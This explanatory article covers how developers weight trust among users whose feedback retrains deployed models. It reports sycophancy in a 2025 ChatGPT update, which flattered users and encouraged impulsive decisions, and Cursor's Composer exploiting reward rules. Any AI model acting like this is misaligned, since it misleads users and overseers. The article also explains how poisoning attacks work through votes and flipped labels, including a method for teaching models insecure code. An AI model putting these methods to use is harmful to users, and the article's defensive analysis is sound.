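# Weighting trust across sources when models learn from live user interactions

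## What does it mean to weight trust when a model learns from its users?

Developers can keep training an AI model after its release, using the votes, corrections and behaviour of its users. They then have to decide how much each person's feedback should count. They can count all feedback equally, or they can give each source a trust weight, a number that scales how much that source can change the model. A source with a weight of zero has no effect on training. A source is usually a user account, but it can also be a paid rater or a device. Weighting can protect a model from sabotage and sloppy feedback, but it also takes influence away from people, some of whom have done nothing wrong.

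### A model that retrains every five hours

The coding tool Cursor is an unusually well-documented case. It was renamed Grok Build at the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026), but its published accounts of training use the old name. Two of its models learn from live use. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and Composer edits files and runs commands to carry out an instruction. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), by Jackson, Trapani and two colleagues at the company, describes how this works. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well.

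Each cycle starts in the editor, where Cursor's software records how people respond to Composer's work. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from interactions with the current checkpoint, the saved version of the model now in service. It turns them into reward signals, the scores that training pushes the model to raise. It then calculates how to adjust the model's parameters and produces a new checkpoint. Before release, the team tests this checkpoint on evaluations that include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). If the team sees no significant regression, it deploys the checkpoint. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so users can use several versions of Composer in a day. Tab has been updated even more often, every two hours, according to notes to an interview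 with a Cursor researcher on the podcast Latent Space.

Training cycles are short because feedback on the model now in training is more useful than feedback on an earlier version that behaved differently. Even so, Jackson and colleagues call the objective noisy and use large batches to make progress. They also have to repair reward rules that Composer learns to exploit. Their published gains are modest. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, where different users got different versions, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster.

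Nothing Cursor has published suggests that it trusts some users more than others. Jackson and colleagues write of aggregating user responses but never mention whose. The technical report is mostly about training on simulated sessions, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* covers synthetic tasks and a way of correcting individual mistakes; neither mentions weighting by user. This is weak evidence that Cursor treats users alike, since a company with a filter against abuse has good reason not to advertise it.

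Cursor does publish one filter, which is based on consent. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* states that the company does not train on data from anyone who has Privacy Mode on. Privacy Mode is the default for teams, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, and administrators can enforce it. Many professional programmers therefore have a weight of zero for reasons unrelated to the quality of their judgment, and Composer probably learns disproportionately from individuals outside such teams.

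Users can also influence a model without contributing training examples. The speaker in a 2026 Cursor talk described an outer loop in which user feedback and A/B tests guide the choice of evaluations and harder training problems, according to a summary by the conference series AI Engineer. Weighting training examples by trust does not affect this kind of influence.

### What counts as feedback

Cursor's two behavioural measures, whether an edit survives and whether the next message sounds unhappy, are implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that the model's developer interprets as a judgment. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgment, such as a thumbs-up, a rating or a written correction. It is easier to interpret but very scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measured this scarcity at Google, using nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who had a chat assistant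 in their code editor. The developers pressed a thumb button on roughly 200 of about 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. A language model that classified the tone of their follow-up messages found a positive or negative signal in about 8%.

The larger supply contains more errors. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, the automatic label agreed with theirs 75% of the time. The classifier had particular trouble with pasted error logs, which it tended to label as negative until the team separated the log from what the developer had written. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) points out more generally that the meaning of a follow-up message depends on the conversation around it. For example, "Make it shorter" may be a complaint or just the next step.

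This differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older and more common way of training on human judgment. In RLHF, a developer typically pays raters to compare a model's answers under written guidelines, then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. The reward model scores new answers from the model in training, and an optimiser uses the scores to adjust that model's parameters, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Paid raters may not want what ordinary users want, which is the main argument *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives for training on users directly. But a developer chooses its raters, instructs them and can dismiss them, whereas it does not screen users.

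Much of the published research also does not use a live loop. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), for instance, reports training on a fixed set of past conversations and describes a continually updating model as a promising next step. In a live loop, people can see how the model responded to their last round of feedback and adjust the next round.

### Weighting a person, a message or a signal type

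Suppose someone presses thumbs-down on an answer. The developer could give less weight to everything from that account, to that vote alone, or to thumbs-down votes in general. People tend to confuse these options when they talk about trusting feedback, but they address different concerns.

Han and colleagues, at Meta, weighted whole types of signal. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, or "Love" reaction, to a message, and do so on about 0.1% of them. The team trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3). Raising the weight on Love from 0 to 0.1 increased the rate of Love reactions in a live test by 9.7%, and raising it to 0.3 increased the rate by 28%. The helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively. The choice of weight matters, as OpenAI also found in 2025 when an update trained partly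 on thumbs ratings made ChatGPT flatter its users. But Han and colleagues gave every heart the same weight, whether it came from a careful user or a prankster.

Sampling can also weight some feedback more heavily, even if the code doesn't specify any weights. In Meta's training set for the Love model, 10% of examples had hearts, compared with 0.1% in real traffic. Relative to a message without a heart, each heart therefore counted about 111 times as much as it would have at its natural frequency.

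*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) starts from the observation that a single user message may support several changes to a model's behaviour, each suited to different tasks, or may give no reliable basis for any lasting change. Even trustworthy people often send messages of the latter kind, so trust in the user is not enough to decide what the model should learn from a message.

### The weighted loss

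Most of these schemes fit one formula. Training lowers a total loss, and a trust weight multiplies each example's contribution to it:

L(θ) = Σᵢ w(sᵢ) · ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, xᵢ for an output in its context, yᵢ for the feedback on that output and sᵢ for the source of the feedback. ℓ measures how badly the model fits the example. An example with weight 0.5 contributes half as much to the gradient as it would with weight 1. Only the ratios between weights matter much, since doubling all of them does little more than make each training step larger.

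Setting every weight to 1 looks neutral, and per vote it is. Per person it is nothing of the kind. Take 1,000 users, of whom 900 vote once a month and 100 vote forty times. The heavy voters cast 4,000 of the 4,900 votes, so a tenth of the people hold 82% of the total weight. A developer who wants equal say per person must divide each vote's weight by the number of votes that its source cast. Dividing by the square root of that number is a compromise, and leaves the heavy voters with 41%. (Share of weight is only a rough guide to influence. Feedback that endorses what the model already does barely moves it, however much weight it carries.)

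A deployed system shows the correction at work. When someone opens Xiaobu, the phone maker OPPO's assistant, with over 150 million monthly users, it suggests a few things to ask. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InitGen*, describe how they retrain the model behind these suggestions every day on users' clicks. Their loss has the form above, with a weight built from two parts. One depends on the user's activity group:

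w_u = σ(CTR_avg − CTR_group) + 0.5

CTR is the click-through rate in percent, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A group that clicks at the average rate gets a weight of exactly 1, groups that click more often get lower weights, and all weights stay between 0.5 and 1.5. With an average rate of 1.06%, a group that clicks at 2.01% gets a weight of 0.78, and a group that clicks at 0.78% gets 1.07.

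Though these adjustments are mild, adding the activity weight raised the click rate by 5.7% overall. Nearly all the benefit went to people who had clicked less than average in the past, whose rate rose from 0.78% to 0.85%, while more frequent clickers stayed at about 2%. The other part of the weight applies to each record and uses the score that a separate ranking model gave to the displayed suggestions as a proxy for how far to trust the outcome. Adding it raised the click rate by a further 19.6%. Shi and colleagues tested each change against the previous version in different weeks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The activity weight corrects for balance but doesn't account for whether a person's clicks are honest or well judged, which a full trust weight would have to estimate.

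### How many people a weighted crowd is worth

Unequal weights have a price, because a crowd in which a few people dominate gives a less precise reading of opinion than its headcount suggests. The effective number of raters expresses that price as a number of people:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The formula, which survey statisticians call Kish's effective sample size, gives the number of equally weighted people whose average would have the same random error as the weighted average. It assumes that people judge independently and with equal noise.

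Suppose a developer gives 100 trusted users a weight of 1 and another 900 a weight of 0.1. The weights sum to 190, which squared is 36,100, and the squared weights sum to 100 + 9 = 109. Dividing 36,100 by 109 shows that the 1,000 users count as about 331 equally weighted ones. On a question that splits people evenly, the margin of error widens from about 3 percentage points to about 5. If the 900 users instead have a weight of 0.5, the effective number is about 931. Weights that stay between 0.5 and 1.5, as OPPO's activity weight does, reduce the effective number by at most a quarter if each person supplies one record.

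The same calculation can be applied to the heavy voters. If each person's votes all express one consistent opinion, the 100 people with forty votes each carry a weight of 40, the other 900 each carry a weight of 1, and the effective number is about 149. Counting every vote equally therefore concentrates influence more than the deliberate 1-to-0.1 scheme does, so a developer can't avoid concentrating influence just by declining to weight users.

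However, a high effective number doesn't prove that the weighting is sound. The formula counts a hundred accounts controlled by one person as a hundred people. It also assumes that all sources are equally noisy. When some are less accurate than others, giving them less weight can make the result more precise even as n_eff falls.

### Where the weights come from

The crudest method is an allowlist: the developer trains only on feedback from approved sources, so every weight is 1 or 0. Reliability estimation infers each source's accuracy from how its answers compare with other people's, or with the known answers to test questions called gold items. A reputation system raises or lowers a source's weight according to its record, and has to withstand Sybil attacks, in which one attacker acts through many accounts. Anomaly detection flags feedback or accounts with unusual patterns. Robust aggregation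 combines contributions so that a few extreme ones cannot control the result, much as a median resists outliers better than an average does. Engineers find it particularly useful in federated learning, where many people's devices compute updates to one shared model without sending in their data.

### Four reasons why feedback can look wrong

Several of these methods treat disagreement, with the majority or with an answer key, as a warning sign. People disagree for quite different reasons.

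Some users maliciously give feedback to change what the model learns, which is known as poisoning. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial". They tried a light safety filter on the data for their Love model, but it helped only marginally. They left the adversarial examples in and relied on the separate safety reward to limit the damage.

Others are careless and click without reading, or try the buttons to see what happens. Nam and colleagues handled a version of this by studying only developers who had made more than ten requests, to leave out newcomers testing the assistant with greetings. Carelessness does less harm than malice because careless clicks don't consistently favor one answer. Suppose 60% of 800 sincere users prefer answer A to answer B. Adding 200 people who click at random lowers A's share to 58%, while adding 200 who all vote for B lowers it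 to 48%, so A loses.

A third group of users report their reactions honestly but cannot judge what they are reacting to. A developer may dislike a correct answer they do not understand, or like a plausible one that is subtly wrong. Nam and colleagues regard this as a basic problem for any evaluation that relies on feedback. Such errors often run in the same direction, so averaging over more users does not cancel them out. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives an example from thumbs ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude. Users tended to rate conversations favourably when these could disempower them, for instance by leaving them with false beliefs, and all of them may have been rating carefully and honestly. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply, so the finding is only suggestive.

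The last group is honest users who are in a minority. A programmer who deletes Composer's comments because her company forbids them is right about what she needs, but her feedback may be hard to tell from an error when it is compared with everyone else's. Discounting such people can make the model worse for the majority too. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) tested the effect of adding different groups of users to recommender systems' training data. Heavy users with unusual tastes improved overall recommendations the most on all three datasets, although on the one from the review site Yelp, extra users of any kind helped only slightly. This complicates the case for giving all heavy users less weight. Jackson and colleagues are exploring a different remedy, which is to tailor Composer to organisations whose coding patterns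 differ from the norm. The programmer's deletions would then shape her own company's version without having to be weighed against other companies' feedback.

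## What goes wrong when every user's feedback counts the same?

If every user's feedback counts the same, a few determined users can teach a model something false, as researchers have demonstrated on small models. Many users giving sincere feedback can also teach a model bad behavior. This failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Weighting individual users by trust could help against deliberate manipulation, but it would have done little to prevent the flattery.

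### An attacker who can only prompt and vote

Most research on poisoning assumes a powerful attacker, typically one who can write both the prompts and the answers in the training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with only an ordinary user's access, who can type prompts and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down while the model writes every answer.

Users can't reward a falsehood until the model states it. The attacker gets around this by prompting the model to give the false answer some of the time and an ordinary answer the rest of the time, then upvoting only the false one. The ordinary answers are needed because the vote would teach the model very little if the falsehood always appeared.

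Hillel and colleagues, at MIT, ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. They trained it with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a method that learns from single up or down votes and doesn't need comparisons between two answers. The loss for one vote is

ℓ = 1 − σ(f · β · (r − z₀))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The term r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer is under the model in training than under the model as it was before. z₀ is a baseline for how far the model has drifted in general, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. After a thumbs-up, training can lower the loss by making that answer more likely. The formula doesn't depend on who voted or why, so every source has a trust weight of 1.

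The training set held 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned and 1,800 came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary feedback. In the first test, the falsehood concerned an invented animal. After training, the team dropped the attacker's special prompts and asked the model to choose between two statements, one of which treated the animal as real. The model picked the false statement 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also contained the question that later users would ask. An attacker who could write directly into the training data raised the rate to 97%.

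The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked for a drop in general ability before release, as many do, would have seen nothing wrong.

The team also tried more harmful goals. In a test with false financial headlines, the model's preference for the false version rose from 34% to about 81%. In a coding test, the attacker rewarded programs that skip a standard security check when connecting to a website. The trained model preferred the insecure version in 53% of two-way choices and wrote it in 60% of open-ended tasks.

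That last figure is the most worrying, because for the other goals the attack mostly failed once the model had to answer in its own words. Asked openly about the animal or the news, the model went back to its original answers, even when the team used 5,000 training examples and poisoned 40% of them. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The team's conference poster gives 11% for the animal and 8% for the news, also at large volumes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that pushing a model towards something it already knows how to produce is easier than making it assert a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. The model already knows how to write insecure code. Such code also runs normally, so honest users have little reason to downvote it.

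In the revised version of *LLM Hypnosis*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR listed in 2026, Hillel and colleagues also checked their results on a second small model, Qwen 2.5-7B. They used OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, without training it, only to confirm that a strong model would respond to the prompts as intended. It did, giving the attacker's answer 43% of the time. They also repeated the attack with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. The effect was about 11% in the two-way choice and 5% in open-ended answers, which they call comparable to KTO, though it looks a good deal weaker. They tested no defences and note that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate.

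### Why honest votes on other subjects barely dilute the attack

In Hillel and colleagues' tests with the false headlines, the number of poisoned votes mattered far more than their share of the total, so a popular product's many honest votes may not protect it. The tests varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The attack had a statistically significant effect with 100 poisoned examples. When the researchers mixed in 10,000 clean examples, at what they describe as a ratio of 1 to 100, the model still preferred the false headline 73% of the time.

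Their explanation is that the poisoned votes all push the model the same way, while the clean votes push it in directions that have nothing to do with the falsehood. They did not measure this directly, but a little arithmetic shows why it is plausible. Consider only the direction of change that makes the falsehood more likely. Over one pass through the data, the total push in that direction is roughly

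push = N · a + Σⱼ cⱼ

where N is the number of poisoned votes, a is the push from each one, and cⱼ is the push from clean vote j. Someone who upvotes a pasta recipe is changing the model slightly, but not consistently for or against a claim about the stock market. The cⱼ are therefore small and point both ways. Suppose each has a typical size of a tenth of a. Random pushes add up in proportion to the square root of their number, so 10,000 of them come to about 0.1a × 100 = 10a in one direction or the other. The 100 poisoned votes contribute 100a.

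An attacker who casts 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 honest users is close to unopposed, because most of those users are voting on other subjects. Honest users cancel the attack only if they happen to raise the same subject and vote the other way. If each of those votes has as much effect as a poisoned one, 100 of them are enough. Subjects that people often ask about therefore get some protection, but obscure ones get almost none, so an attacker has a strong reason to pick an obscure one.

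The result also depends on the training recipe. Hillel and colleagues kept the batch size fixed and usually went through the data once, so more clean examples meant more training steps, and the model still trained on every poisoned vote. A developer who takes a fixed number of steps per update, each on a random sample of the available votes, would do better, because doubling the clean votes would halve the number of poisoned votes used in training. Cursor's very large batches could have a similar effect if the number of steps stays the same as the data grows.

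Weighting by person would help more. If all 100 poisoned votes came from one account and the developer gave every account the same total weight, the attacker's push would fall from 100a to a, until the attacker opened more accounts.

### How few poisoned preferences are enough

Theory gives a partial answer. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed an attacker who flips labels in an existing set of comparisons, so that the worse answer counts as the preferred one. They studied DPO on a simplified kind of model, in which the log-probability of an answer depends linearly on its features. In that setting each flip shifts the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the model, by a fixed vector. The vector stays the same however far training has progressed, and its length is at most 2β, where β is DPO's own sensitivity setting. To make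 training settle on a particular target, the attacker's flips have to cancel the pull of the clean data away from it. If ‖g†‖ is the strength of that pull, then

number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

With β at 0.1 and a pull of 10, the attacker needs at least 50 flips. Even 50 may not be enough, because the available flips may not point in the right directions. Yang and colleagues show that deciding whether any set of flips will work is computationally hard in general.

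The formula helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. One is that dilution barely matters. The other is an earlier theoretical result by Nika and others (2025), reported by Yang and colleagues, that an attacker adding new comparisons needs a number that grows in proportion to the original dataset. Clean comparisons that oppose the attacker's goal add to ‖g†‖, but those with no bearing on it don't. An attacker who wants to change the model's behavior on questions that many people vote on therefore needs more comparisons as the data grows, while one targeting a rare question may not.

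Experiments have found that very small shares of poisoned data can affect a model, although their attackers were usually stronger. *SAFER* (2025) summarises two results from 2024. In one, poisoning 0.5% of the data used for DPO was enough to plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. In the other, researchers manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the preference labels, chosen for their influence. In *RLHFPoison* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues studied what a malicious paid rater could do by flipping rankings. Their attack made a model write longer answers, which cost more to produce, and left its safety training intact.

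An attacker who chooses the right examples needs fewer of them. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, the attacker uses gradients to calculate how far each candidate example would shift the model's preference towards the target, and keeps the most effective ones. An ordinary user of a closed product has no direct access to those gradients and would have to guess which examples work best.

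*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark for this kind of attack, found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned preferences and the change in the model's behaviour. This means that going from 1% to 2% has about as much effect as going from 5% to 10%, so a filter that catches half of the poison removes much less than half of the effect.

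Still, a model can learn a poisoned preference without acting on it much. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs in which 10% of the pairs favoured answers hostile to AI. A Pythia-based model preferred the hostile answer in 6.5% of those pairs before training and 98.7% after it. For a Qwen model, the share rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. But the attack had only limited success on new prompts. DPO rewards a model for ranking one answer above another, which the model can do without becoming likely to write the preferred answer. The gap that Hillel and colleagues found between two-way choices and open-ended answers may have a similar cause. Because of this gap, studies that measure only preferences overstate the effect users would see.

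Percentages from these fixed datasets are hard to apply to a live product. If a service collects a million votes for an update, 0.5% is 5,000 votes, which would take one person a long time to cast. But if an attack's success depends on the number of bad votes rather than their share of the total, a few hundred might be enough. Nobody has published a test at that scale, so it remains uncertain how much effort it would take to attack a large deployed model.

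When a program can check an answer, for instance by running tests on code, a developer can reward the model based on the result instead of user votes. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that an attacker then has no preference labels to corrupt, but it also cites work showing that attackers can still poison such training when untrusted computers generate the answers. A program can't check tone, usefulness or taste in this way, and these are a large part of what developers want to learn from users.

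### Has anyone done this to a deployed model?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone poisoning a deployed language model through its feedback buttons. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists feedback manipulation as a current threat, but its example is a hypothetical travel agent rather than a real incident. The organised campaigns that journalists have found target other data. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community with 46,000 followers devoted to data poisoning. Such groups post false stories online for AI systems to pick up, and once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

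This absence is only mildly reassuring. An attack of the kind Hillel and colleagues describe leaves general test scores unchanged and shows up mainly on the subject the attacker chose, so a company might never notice it, and one that did would not have to announce it. On the other hand, attackers may prefer to post text on the open web, which is easier than finding out whether a company trains on a given vote.

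The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and two messaging apps in March 2016. It is the only one of the four prominent real-world poisoning cases in a review by INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, that involves a chatbot's users. Tay was soon posting racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to a history in the AI Incident Database. It is unclear how much of this behaviour Tay learned from users. Users could make it repeat anything by telling it to "repeat after me" (CNN, 2016), which requires no learning. Others coaxed it into agreeing with hateful statements. Tay's website said it would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, and a case record on PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks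 on AI systems, states that Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a specific vulnerability but did not explain what the vulnerability was (The Next Web, 2016). Tay shows that people will organise to corrupt a public chatbot for fun, but it is weak evidence about how votes change a model's parameters.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

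The better-documented failure involved no attacker. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT updates on several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and altered how the model handled memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill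 and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that when one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the model replied that the idea "has potential".

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of many candidate versions, known inside the company as HH, stood out in these tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

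OpenAI had expert testers try each new model by hand, and several said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the objection to the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Its members found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and they set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says testers were more concerned about tone and style, and concedes that sycophancy was not an explicit part of the hands-on testing. None of the evaluations that could have blocked the release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI gave its positive numbers more weight than a few people's impressions.

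ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollout, which began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Complaints started at once. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

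The thumbs signal's share of the blame is less certain than retellings suggest. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the teams who examined HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in its published account, calling its explanation an early assessment and saying that every change in the update may have contributed. It has not released the weights, or an experiment that removes only the thumbs signal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates were too flattering, which would include the version OpenAI went back to. The new signal was therefore probably not the only cause.

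### Why removing bad users would not have fixed it

Neither account of the episode mentions malicious voting. People pressed thumbs-up on answers they enjoyed, and the model learned to produce more of them. OpenAI's mistake was giving this type of signal too much weight relative to the others.

A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a model can give either a candid answer or a flattering one, which score as follows:

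| | Primary reward | Share of votes that are thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The developer combines the two columns, giving the votes a weight of w and the primary reward a weight of 1 − w. The candid answer leads by 0.2 on the primary reward and trails by 0.4 on votes, so it has the higher combined score when 0.2 × (1 − w) is greater than 0.4 × w, which is true when w is below one third. Above one third, training favours flattery, even though every voter is sincere and the primary reward has not changed.

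When users like the wrong thing, more accurate data about what they like makes the problem slightly worse. Suppose a tenth of the voters had clicked at random, half up and half down. Their votes would have pulled the two thumbs-up rates closer together, to 0.50 and 0.86, and flattery would have won only once w passed about 36%. A developer who had set w at 35% and then removed the random clickers would have switched the model from candour to flattery.

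Weighting users by how well they agree with others would not have helped either, because most of those who voted apparently enjoyed the flattery. A model can also learn to save such behaviour for the users most susceptible to it, which makes the problem harder to see in averages. Suitable remedies are to give the votes less weight overall or to add a separate signal that penalises sycophancy directly. OpenAI's promised changes mostly take the second approach, but in testing, and none would make one user's vote count for more than another's. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and take hands-on testing more seriously.

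OpenAI also said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That is a sensible goal, but the obvious measure is whether people come back, and HH did well on that too. The A/B tests had a similar weakness. They relied on thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they largely measured what the training signal had already measured, from the same users. The useful warning came from a few specialists who knew how the model was supposed to sound, and OpenAI gave their judgment less weight than users' feedback.

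## When should only vetted people be allowed to teach the model?

An allowlist gives approved sources a weight of one and everyone else a weight of zero. It works best for questions with written rules or checkable answers, when a small group can supply enough judgments and the developer fears a flood of fake accounts. It works less well for questions of taste and usefulness, because vetting tends to select people who share the developer's view. It also concentrates influence, so one dishonest insider can do more damage than one dishonest user.

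### Ways onto the list

A developer can admit people because they pass a test, hold a credential, prove their identity, pay, or receive an invitation. A test shows that someone could do the work on the day they took it. A credential such as a medical licence shows training, though probably not in judging chatbots. An identity check shows only that a real person controls the account. That person may still be careless or hostile, and the check drives away honest people who don't want to give a software company their passport.

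Requiring payment makes influence over the model cost money. Suppose every account has the same total weight and costs $20 a month. Someone who wants the weight of 100 accounts must then spend $2,000 a month, which would deter a prankster but not a government. Business status can also keep users out of training instead of qualifying them for it, as it does for the teams that Cursor's Privacy Mode excludes.

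Invitations tend to go to people the inviters already know. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on requests from customers it had admitted from a waitlist. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the first people on that waitlist were OpenAI employees, which tilted the customer base towards their networks.

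### How OpenAI screened the InstructGPT raters

The same paper describes how OpenAI vetted the people who judged the model's answers. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data supplier Scale AI. Candidates marked which prompts and answers contained sensitive material and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these labels and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these replies from 1 to 7. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

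The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels and rankings, and an average grade of 6 for the writing, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively.

They also hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them, and kept that group's judgments out of the training data. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and the unscreened ones 77.3%, so screening did not increase agreement. This doesn't mean screening failed, because the tests selected people who were alert to harm, and such people may find more to disagree about.

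Screened and unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. So for ordinary comparisons, it mattered little which contractors did the judging. But the researchers never trained a second model on the unscreened raters' judgments, which would have shown how much the screening helped. Both sets of raters were also contractors from the same suppliers, so comparing them doesn't show what the wider public would prefer.

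### Should raters have to agree with the developer's staff?

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes two standard screens for raters, agreement with experts and agreement with other raters. For InstructGPT, the experts were OpenAI's own researchers, and the cutoff was 75% agreement. Candidates apparently had to match the researchers about as often as researchers match each other, which was only 73% of the time in an earlier project on summaries. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed.

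There is a good case for such a test. The developer is responsible for what the model does, and on open-ended tasks it has little besides its own staff's judgment to test people against. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers and their hired raters agreed on 38% of choices about sentiment and 46% of choices about summaries, where guessing would have given 25%. This made quality control harder for the supplier, since disagreement could come from a bad rater or a hard question. Staff judgment can also be better than users' judgment, as it was with the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

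The main objection to vetting is that people chosen for agreeing with the staff also share the staff's mistakes. InstructGPT sometimes hedged, giving several possible answers to a simple question that had a fairly clear one. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because their instructions told raters to reward humility about what the model knew. Hiring more raters under the same instructions would have repeated the error, and a rater who marked the hedging down might have looked unreliable.

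*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes extension, evidence and authority as roles that raters can play. Agreement with the developer's staff is the right test for raters who extend the developer's judgment to more cases than the staff have time to read. But if raters supply evidence about something outside the company, such as whether legal advice is sound, or have some authority of their own over how the model should behave, requiring agreement excludes the people most able to correct the staff. A developer could sensibly require agreement on written safety rules but not on tone and usefulness, where users often know more than the staff do.

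### What gold items can prove

Gold items replace the staff's opinion with a known answer. A developer can set them as an entrance test or hide them among a rater's ordinary tasks. If a rater has probability p of getting each item right, the chance of getting at least m right out of n is

P(pass) = Σₖ₌ₘⁿ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For someone guessing on ten yes-or-no questions, all 1,024 patterns of right and wrong answers are equally likely. Of these, 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 contain at least eight right answers, so the guesser passes 5.5% of the time. A test of 20 questions with the same 80% pass mark cuts this to 0.6%.

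| Chance of a right answer on each item | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 68% | 63% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |

The longer test lets far fewer guessers through, but it would still fail many honest people near the pass mark, including more than a third of raters who are right 80% of the time. It also does little to stop a determined attacker. If someone registers 1,000 accounts and guesses, about 55 pass the short test and 6 pass the long one. But gold items measure only ability, so an attacker who can answer them correctly, or has an AI model that can, gets all 1,000 accounts through.

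Hidden gold items can catch people who stop trying after they are hired, but slowly. If one task in twenty is a gold item, a rater will have judged 400 tasks before the developer has 20 results. The developer therefore needs a way to withdraw that rater's earlier judgments. Gold items on other subjects won't catch a rater who cheats on only one.

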